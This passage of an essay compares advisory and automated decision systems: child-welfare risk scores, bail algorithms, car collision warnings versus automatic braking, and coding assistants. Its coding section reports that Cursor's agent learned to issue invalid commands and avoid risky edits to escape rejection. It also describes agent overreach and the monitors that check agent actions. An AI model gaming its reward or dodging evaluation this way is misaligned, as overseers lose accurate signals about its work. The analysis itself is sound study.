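The strongest field evidence for the safeguard claim comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody phones the county's hotline about a child who may be neglected, a call worker recommends whether to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the family's records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. Workers saw the highest score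 that either model gave any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", though a supervisor could waive it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what workers did when a technical fault made some scores wrong. During each call, the tool looked up facts about the family in the county's databases. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the wrong scores were too low.

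The researchers compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data. The recalculated scores can differ from what the tool should have displayed because records change as a case develops. For example, the county may later identify a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the false zeros. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

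Workers often departed from the wrong scores in the direction of the correct ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The investigators could not see the scores, so the scores did not influence their findings.

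The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the history that the tool had read as zero. They could therefore easily check the score as well as dismiss it. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found no clear difference between experienced and newer child protection workers in how they handled wrong risk scores. But workers responded much less to scores that were too high than to scores that were too low. For cases with similar details and the same displayed score, they were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was right, and only about four points less likely if it was too high. An inflated score may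 be harder to spot, or workers may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger.

None of this proves that workers noticed the errors, because someone who never looked at the score and relied only on the records would have produced the same pattern. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes a February 2017 survey in which only 39% of call workers said they always or almost always used the tool.

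The tool did have some influence. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label, workers investigated 58% before the tool's introduction and 71% afterwards. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a reanalysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that the change was concentrated in these cases and that the score otherwise had little clear effect. Workers may have resisted the wrong scores partly because they did not rely heavily on any scores.

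The mandatory label took more effort to reject, and the protection may have been weaker there. In the 2020 paper, workers investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the label, compared with 66% of all labelled cases, which suggests some resistance to wrong labels. In the reanalysis, workers investigated wrongly labelled cases more often than similar cases with no label, and the investigations of wrongly labelled cases seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias, but there were only 41 wrongly labelled cases.

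### How long the fault lasted

De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the fault was discovered some time after the tool was introduced. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to 1 February 2019, 30 months after the launch, and report that call workers did not know about the fault. The county may have discovered it well before finishing the repair.

In the 2017 survey, nearly three quarters of workers said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, contacting technical staff or checking the data themselves. Some of these scores may have been correct, since any forecast will sometimes look wrong to someone who knows more about the family. Workers can therefore easily mistake a real fault for ordinary disagreement with the score.

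This fits the hidden-cost claim fairly well. Workers investigated families that the tool had scored too low, which prevented some of the harm that might have exposed the fault. The override record also captured these corrections poorly, because workers needed special approval to reject a mandatory label but not to investigate a family with a low score. The most common kind of correction therefore looked like normal use of the tool.

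Ignorability was only one reason the fault lasted so long. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that its quality checks were inadequate. The original design had about 1,000 variables, many nearly identical but calculated by separate scripts, and no automatic warning for unusual values. Some variables drew on tables of finished records, but at the time of the call the information was still in temporary tables. That could explain the false zeros, though the department does not make the connection.

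An automatic system with the same poor checks would have had the same fault, and nobody would have corrected its decisions. It might have caused a scandal sooner, but only after more children had been harmed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But they also see a risk that workers would have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which had protected families from the wrong scores.

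The county disclosed the fault and let researchers study it, which the researchers say few organisations do. The second version of the tool, introduced in late 2018, required supervisors to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a case it classed as high risk (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). This rule gives the county a much better record of one kind of override. Families are less able to report errors. Neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

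### Overrides that hide whether the advice was right

The evidence from Allegheny is incomplete because investigators assessed only the families that workers chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

The problem is especially serious in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial. A risk score estimates whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. If the judge detains a defendant with a low score, nobody learns whether the score was right.

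Suppose a score calls 100 defendants safe. A strict judge releases 80 of them, four of whom miss court or commit a crime, and detains the other 20. If the judge chose those 20 at random, about one would have done the same if released. If the judge saw signs of danger that the score missed, perhaps ten would have. The court's records look the same in both cases, so the score may have been wrong about from four to 24 of the 100 defendants.

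*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges may act on information missing from the data, so outcomes for the defendants they release can be misleading evidence about those they detain. Researchers can estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing so rests on unverifiable assumptions.

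Overrides in the other direction, where a judge releases someone with a high risk score, create evidence because the court finds out what that person does. A system that automatically detained everyone with a high score would never test the prediction that they were dangerous, so advisory use can make a score's false alarms easier to discover.

Randomly assigning cases to judges helps with the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies in courts where assignment is close to random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge in the same court gets 100 similar defendants whom the score also rated safe.

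| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 95 |
| Released and caused trouble | 4 | 8 |
| Detained, so outcome unknown | 20 | 5 |
| Possible number of wrong "safe" scores | 4 to 24 | 8 to 13 |

If the two groups are alike, the lenient judge's results apply to the strict judge's defendants too, and about 8 to 13 of them would have caused trouble if released. Four of those the strict judge released did, so the 20 detained must include four to nine more who would have. A random choice of 20 would have included about two, so the strict judge's overrides were better than chance, even though at least 11 of the 20 would have caused no trouble.

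This solves the problem only partly, because nobody released the last five defendants. Real groups also differ by chance, and judges may affect defendants' behaviour in other ways, such as through the conditions they set. Bail complicates matters further, because whether defendants go free can depend on whether they can pay.

### Bail judges who override the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) uses methods of this kind to study bail judges in one American city. It compares misconduct among the defendants each judge released with estimated misconduct if the algorithm had chosen who to release. The comparison holds the number of people released equal, because a judge could prevent all misconduct by releasing nobody.

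When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Call workers in Allegheny could look up a family's history and find that the score didn't fit it, but a judge who disagrees with a working algorithm about what a defendant will do next month can't look up the answer. The Allegheny results therefore support the safeguard claim mainly for errors that people can check, and they do not show that workers could outperform the tool when it was working properly.

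In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded that they could not say whether the tool alone or workers using it were more accurate. They had first estimated that the tool would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied better data, the estimates changed to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers.

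Workers using the tool reduced racial differences. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the tool alone, selecting the same number of cases, would have sent 66% of those involving Black children for investigation and 51% of the others. The workers investigated 62% and 53%.

The county suspected that its workers overrode the tool too often. Under the first version, they investigated only 61% of the cases with a mandatory label. In many of the other cases, the children were older and the allegation did not sound like abuse, but hospital data confirmed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury. Call workers had little chance to find this out for themselves, since they did not normally learn what became of the families (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

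Judges get some feedback, mostly when a release goes badly. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have been harmless. A recommendation can change this balance by giving the judge something to cite when defending a decision.

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judges. If so, judges followed the advice partly because it protected them, and their following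 it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

Public pressure can also make advice harder to ignore without improving the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a competitive partisan election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

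### Randomised trials

Researchers can measure whether a risk score helps a judge by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) evaluates such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random subset of first hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime and recommends how strict to be. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit.

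Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the judge sees the score for 1,000 randomly chosen defendants but not for another 1,000, and releases 700 from each group. Of those released, 100 cause trouble in the group with the score and 120 in the group without it, so the judge has released 600 harmless people with the score and 580 without it. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should contain about the same total number of harmless people, so the judge must also have detained about 20 fewer of them with the score. The trial therefore shows how the score changed the number of harmless people detained, but not the number itself.

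In the real trial, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm automatically would have been worse. These results seem to conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, possibly because the trial's only judge resembled the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. *Triage Score* (2026), which develops ways to evaluate and improve such scores, uses data from a second trial of the same assessment, in Utah.

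A larger trial in child protection provides the best evidence that advice can help even when people do not follow it closely. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment in an American county. For some families, teams of about five workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. The teams looked up the score in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it.

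Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. This result largely avoids the selective labels problem, because the hospital records covered children whether or not the county had investigated their families.

The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families, or more of those with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score reduced the work of reviewing a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and whether an investigation would help. A child can be at high risk and still gain little from another visit. The score could therefore help even when a team decided against it, like some of the hospital alerts that doctors dismissed.

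Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every family above a certain score would not have helped. These estimates are less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The teams also discussed each case together and had information about the family that the algorithm did not use, advantages that a judge or a call worker often lacks.

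## Collision warnings compared with automatic braking

Grimon and Mills could only estimate how their algorithm would have done alone, but cars allow a more direct comparison between advice and action. Carmakers have sold some models that only warn the driver of a collision ahead and others, with similar cameras and radar, that also brake automatically.

### From detection to braking

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking usually work as one sequence:

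1. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing.
2. If a collision looks likely, the car warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration.
3. If the driver does not brake or steer away in time, the car applies the brakes.

A driver can disregard the warning by doing nothing, and in many cars can switch it off. If the driver does nothing at the third step, the car brakes. To prevent that, the driver must steer or press the accelerator, which cancels the braking in many cars, or have turned the system off beforehand. The warning is therefore an advisory deployment, and the braking is a decision-making one.

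A collision warning has to come earlier than automatic braking because drivers take time to react. A car travelling at speed *v* and decelerating at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, and a driver who takes *t* seconds to react adds *vt* to that distance. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, and has a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds. Automatic braking can wait until the car is 25 metres away, but the driver needs a warning at 55 metres.

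At 55 metres, many drivers have already seen the danger and are about to brake or change lanes, so the warning seems needless to them. An automatic braking system that waits until 25 metres avoids most of these false alarms. Avoiding them also matters more for automatic braking, because a needless beep is only annoying, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

### How many crashes each prevents

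The best-known comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars with these optional systems to cars of the same models without them. It measured police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) gives the updated results.

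| | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in rear-end crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |

If cars with neither system had 100 rear-end crashes, similar cars with a warning would have 73, and cars that also braked automatically would have 50. Adding automatic braking would prevent almost a third of the crashes that remained with a warning alone. For every 100 rear-end crashes with injuries in cars with neither system, there would be 80 with a warning and 44 with braking as well, a further drop of nearly half. Drivers did not necessarily ignore the warning in all the crashes that braking prevented, since some may have braked too late or too gently.

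People who pay for optional safety equipment may be more careful drivers, which would inflate the figures in both columns of the table. This would affect the gap between the columns less if the two kinds of system had similar buyers. But the results for warnings came from Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo cars, and those for braking from Acura, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo, so some of the gap could reflect differences between these cars or their owners. Cicchino also measured crashes per year of insurance, so cars that people drove less would look safer. The drivers were ordinary car owners, and professional drivers may respond better to warnings.

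A much larger study confirms that automatic braking systems work, though its figures do not separate the effect of the braking from that of the accompanying warning. The study came from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, pooled their data. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, it covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and drew on 21.1 million police-reported crashes.

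Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* by MITRE, the nonprofit that analysed the data. MITRE attributes the improvement to better technology, although the models and their drivers may also have differed between the two periods. Systems that brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9%.

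### Warnings that drivers switch off

A warning cannot help a driver who has turned it off. IIHS researchers measured how often drivers do this by checking the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for servicing. In an early study of 184 Hondas, forward collision warning was on in all but one, but lane-departure warning, which alerts drivers who cross a lane marking without signalling, was on in only a third.

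ITS International reports two likely reasons. Many drivers don't use their turn signals consistently, so they get alerts when they change lanes on purpose. The lane warning was also easier to turn off than the collision warning, because it had its own button near the instrument panel.

The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) describes a later study of vehicles from nine carmakers. Lane-departure warning was on in 51% of 938 vehicles, compared with 93% for front crash prevention and 99% for blind-spot monitoring, so drivers were evidently not rejecting warnings in general.

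Turning off the lane warning probably led to some crashes. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that cars with the warning had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds. If half the drivers had it off and got no benefit from it, the reduction among the others would be about 22%. Cicchino estimated that constant use would have produced a benefit similar to the larger ones in earlier studies. But in an IIHS review of 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane, 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. Many of them could not have responded to any warning, though a car that steered itself back might have helped.

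Carmakers have since made lane systems that people leave on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts. Lane warning or prevention was on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. The newer designs are less annoying but also a little harder to turn off, so drivers liking them more is not the only reason for the higher figure. The figure also doesn't measure how often drivers respond to the alerts.

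The type of alert seems to strongly affect whether drivers leave it on. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* reports that, in the same study, 70% of vehicles with visual speeding alerts had them on, compared with 14% of those with audible ones. A symbol on the dashboard is easier to ignore than a beep, so drivers have less reason to disable it. Making alerts easier to ignore may therefore lead more drivers to keep them on, although a driver looking away from the dashboard will miss a symbol.

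Lane systems improved as carmakers replaced designs that drivers had rejected, which counts against the strongest version of the hidden-cost claim. But researchers had to measure in service bays how many drivers had rejected those designs.

### Honda's false braking, from lawsuit to software update

A driver cannot simply disregard mistaken automatic braking, as they could a false collision warning. If a car brakes hard for a shadow or an overpass, the driver behind may run into it.

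Owners of Honda Accords and CR-Vs sued over sudden braking with nothing in the way. Carscoops says the case lasted eight years, which puts its start in about 2018. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 1.7 million vehicles in February 2022, when it had 278 complaints and six reports of crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022).

In April 2024 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). The investigation by then covered about 3 million vehicles. The agency counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related, based on complaints it had received and Honda's records.

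Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. But according to NHTSA, many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. These owners had noticed the fault and reported it, but still got no repair. Investigators asked American Honda whether the braking events stored in a car matched what its owner had reported. Most systems keep a less complete record of ignored warnings.

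The lawsuit went to trial in March 2026. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California's consumer protection law. Some owners said they had stopped driving their cars because of the braking. According to the Miami Herald, Honda's side pointed out that the manual warned of the system's limits and that owners could turn the system off with a button.

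That defence uses ignorability as a reason to blame the developer less. But an owner who presses the button to stop false braking also loses the correct braking. These owners had to decide in advance about every future emergency, whereas a nurse can reject one wrong dose and accept the next.

On 24 July 2026, Honda told its dealers about a free software update, which it issued as a product update without calling it a recall. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) said that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of "software programming issues". A week later, American Honda replaced this explanation with one saying that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows down. Honda allows dealers 18 minutes to install the update.

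The remedy came more than four years after the investigation opened and about eight years after the lawsuit began. It covers 2018 to 2020 Accords and most 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs, but the federal investigation also included later models of both, up to 2022.

Even with faults like this, automatic braking almost certainly prevents more crashes than it causes. IIHS estimated that it would have prevented at least 700,000 rear-end crashes in 2013 if every vehicle in the United States had been equipped with it. With roughly 250 million vehicles on the road, that is about 8,400 crashes a year for every 3 million vehicles. Going by Cicchino's figures, warnings alone would have prevented a little over half of these, leaving nearly 4,000 a year that only braking would prevent. The 47 reported Honda crashes occurred over several years. Even if only one in 20 such crashes was reported, the total would be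 about 940, still far below the number prevented.

This rough estimate suggests that cars meet the condition under which automation beats advice, since the mistakes of drivers who get only a warning do more harm than the mistakes automatic braking adds. However, the two kinds of mistake harm different people, and a driver whose car brakes for no reason might never have needed the system.

### Whether false braking gets reported and repaired sooner

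The hidden-cost claim implies that people complain more when a machine acts wrongly than when it gives advice they can ignore. A fault in Tesla's cruise control and more advanced driving software supports this, because people complained in large numbers even though they could easily override it. The fault was separate from emergency braking. Owners reported that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph with nothing ahead, and they typically responded by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 25,900 incidents and no crashes among 695,000 vehicles.

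Tesla also responded quickly, releasing software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, after complaints to the regulator began to climb in November 2021. New reports fell to 45 in 2024 and to three in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline may reflect fading interest, because complaints had tended to rise when the problem was in the news. The regulator closed the case in June 2026 without requiring action.

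Other carmakers knew about false braking long before NHTSA knew its full extent. According to WTHR, internal documents show that Nissan knew of a braking problem by spring 2018. When NHTSA agreed to investigate the Nissan Rogue in September 2019, it had received 129 complaints, but its *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) shows that Nissan had 750. In an investigation of Daimler trucks that began in 2023, NHTSA had 32 reports of false braking and the manufacturer had 345. The reports included 24 crashes, and NHTSA was still investigating in late 2025.

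A formal recall helps ensure that cars get repaired. In April 2024, General Motors began notifying the owners of 55,755 vehicles that emergency braking could activate unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026) shows that dealers had repaired 86% of these vehicles after one year and 93% after two. No one has to file similar reports on how many drivers have turned off an irritating warning.

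The evidence that people report false braking is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that companies fix it faster than false warnings is weak. Tesla took months and Honda took years. The share of drivers who left lane systems on rose from about half to 87% between the two IIHS surveys, some seven years apart, so carmakers improved those warnings in roughly the time Honda took. These examples are also a poor sample because they omit false braking that never led to an investigation. A fairer test would follow false warnings and false braking in the same cars and measure how long each took to fix. Even that might understate the benefit of automatic action, because the two functions share sensors and a repair prompted by false braking could also improve the warnings.

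### The American braking rule

A US rule from May 2024 requires forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and pedestrian braking on all new light vehicles. The braking must work at speeds of up to 90 mph. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a history of the dispute by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The original deadline of September 2029 stayed in place.

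On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to September 2031. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal open for public comment for 60 days, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) objected to the proposed delay the day it was announced.

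Almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking, so the delay mainly affects how well it must perform. The regulator has also asked carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the dangers it creates. Stricter requirements could make that problem worse, because a car that must stop from a higher speed has to start braking from further away, when a collision is less certain.

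## Coding assistants, from suggestions to agents

Automatic braking takes over from the driver only in an emergency, but coding assistants have moved from advising to acting in much of a programmer's everyday work. Early ones suggested a few lines of code at a time. Newer ones edit files and run commands themselves, which fits Gwern's prediction that tools would become agents.

### Suggestions that programmers type past

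With inline completion, the editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model, which predicts what comes next. The prediction appears beside the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it, so it is easier to ignore than most AI outputs.

Programmers ignored most of what the early assistants suggested. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) report that GitHub Copilot users accepted 27% of its suggestions, and cite a rate of 10% for an earlier system. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, also surveyed about 2,000 users. Those with higher acceptance rates felt more productive, and acceptance rate predicted this feeling better than whether the accepted code stayed unchanged. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive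 users felt.

The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the assistant. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted more suggestions before were more likely to accept new ones. A company's acceptance rate could therefore rise because it gained less choosy customers.

### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its completion model on these choices. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* in 2025, using a simplified example. The model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

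0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold again, with a benefit of 0.75 and a cost of 0.25. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The current model shows suggestions, with some randomness in what it produces.
2. Each acceptance or rejection becomes a reward.
3. Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.
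4. Cursor releases the updated model and collects new data, because the method needs reactions to the version it is training.

In 2025 a cycle took one and a half to two hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, so they would see about 21 fewer unwanted suggestions.

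This counts against the hidden-cost claim. A programmer can ignore a suggestion with no effort by continuing to type, and the record of that is used to update the model within hours, as happens when someone skips a video in an online feed. The Saudi hospitals' override menus took more effort and produced much less useful information.

### What acceptance fails to measure

Programmers decide quickly whether to accept a suggestion, often before running the code. The model keeps its reward of 0.75 for accepted code even if someone finds a security hole in it six months later. It loses 0.25 when a programmer rejects correct code because they had a different approach in mind. The training data don't distinguish correct rejections from mistaken ones.

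Programmers also throw away much of what they accept. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) traced 452 accepted completions and found that programmers discarded 62.2% of them and kept 13.7% intact in the finished program. Some programmers had probably accepted a suggestion just to try it out.

Cursor now also measures whether its agent's edits stay in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that retraining the agent, Composer, raised this measure by 2.28%. This measure is also hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code from the agent Devin could appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner, depending on how researchers measured survival. Faulty code can also survive because nobody has looked at it.

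Training on users' reactions can teach a model to avoid being judged. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since users could not reject code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The acceptance rate alone could have hidden the problem, because an agent that avoids difficult edits gives users fewer bad ones to reject.

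### Permission prompts

An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Before some actions, the software stops and asks the user for permission.

A permission prompt is formally advisory, but approving it is easier than rejecting it. With a code completion, rejection is the easy response because the programmer can just keep typing. An agent waiting for permission does no work until the user answers, and approving is the quickest way to get it moving. To reject a command sensibly, the user has to read it, work out what it would do, and perhaps tell the agent what to do instead.

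Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put users' approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Users were less passive about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presented for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To find out whether users reject the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

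An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to only 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also ran the study and sells the product. Still, the decline over a session looks much like alert fatigue, and real users take steps to avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users let the company's agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". That permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files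 or send data elsewhere.

### Automatic checks in place of prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It had described the design in March. Actions that only read files go ahead. So do edits inside the project, because users can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions go to a separate model, which allows or blocks them.

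This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence whether it approves an action. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent tries to delete them from a shared server. The model blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

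In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said the check could be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it should not replace such review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in which 720 of an agent's 10,000 actions would have required the user's approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 and blocks seven. The agent finds a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, so the user has to deal with only three requests instead of 720. The reviewer approved about 99% of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users, yet it caught 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test.

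With these checks, the agent makes decisions itself, but people don't necessarily stop supervising it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

### A company that doubled its output

People can also review an agent's finished work. Programmers usually submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

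By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. He et al. attribute an increase of about 50% to developers' own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which may also have included AI.

Human review did not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

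This is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but it is weak evidence about the quality of review. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so careless review could keep reversals down. Programmers also often fix a fault with a further change instead of reversing the original change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

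The number of reversals can also grow while their share of all changes stays stable. By the same estimates, each developer's reversals rose 1.4-fold. If these changes reach customers, they experience more failures even though each change is no more likely to fail. He and colleagues found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, remains possible.

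Code review has become less detailed elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that, by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

### Whether people still need to catch mistakes first

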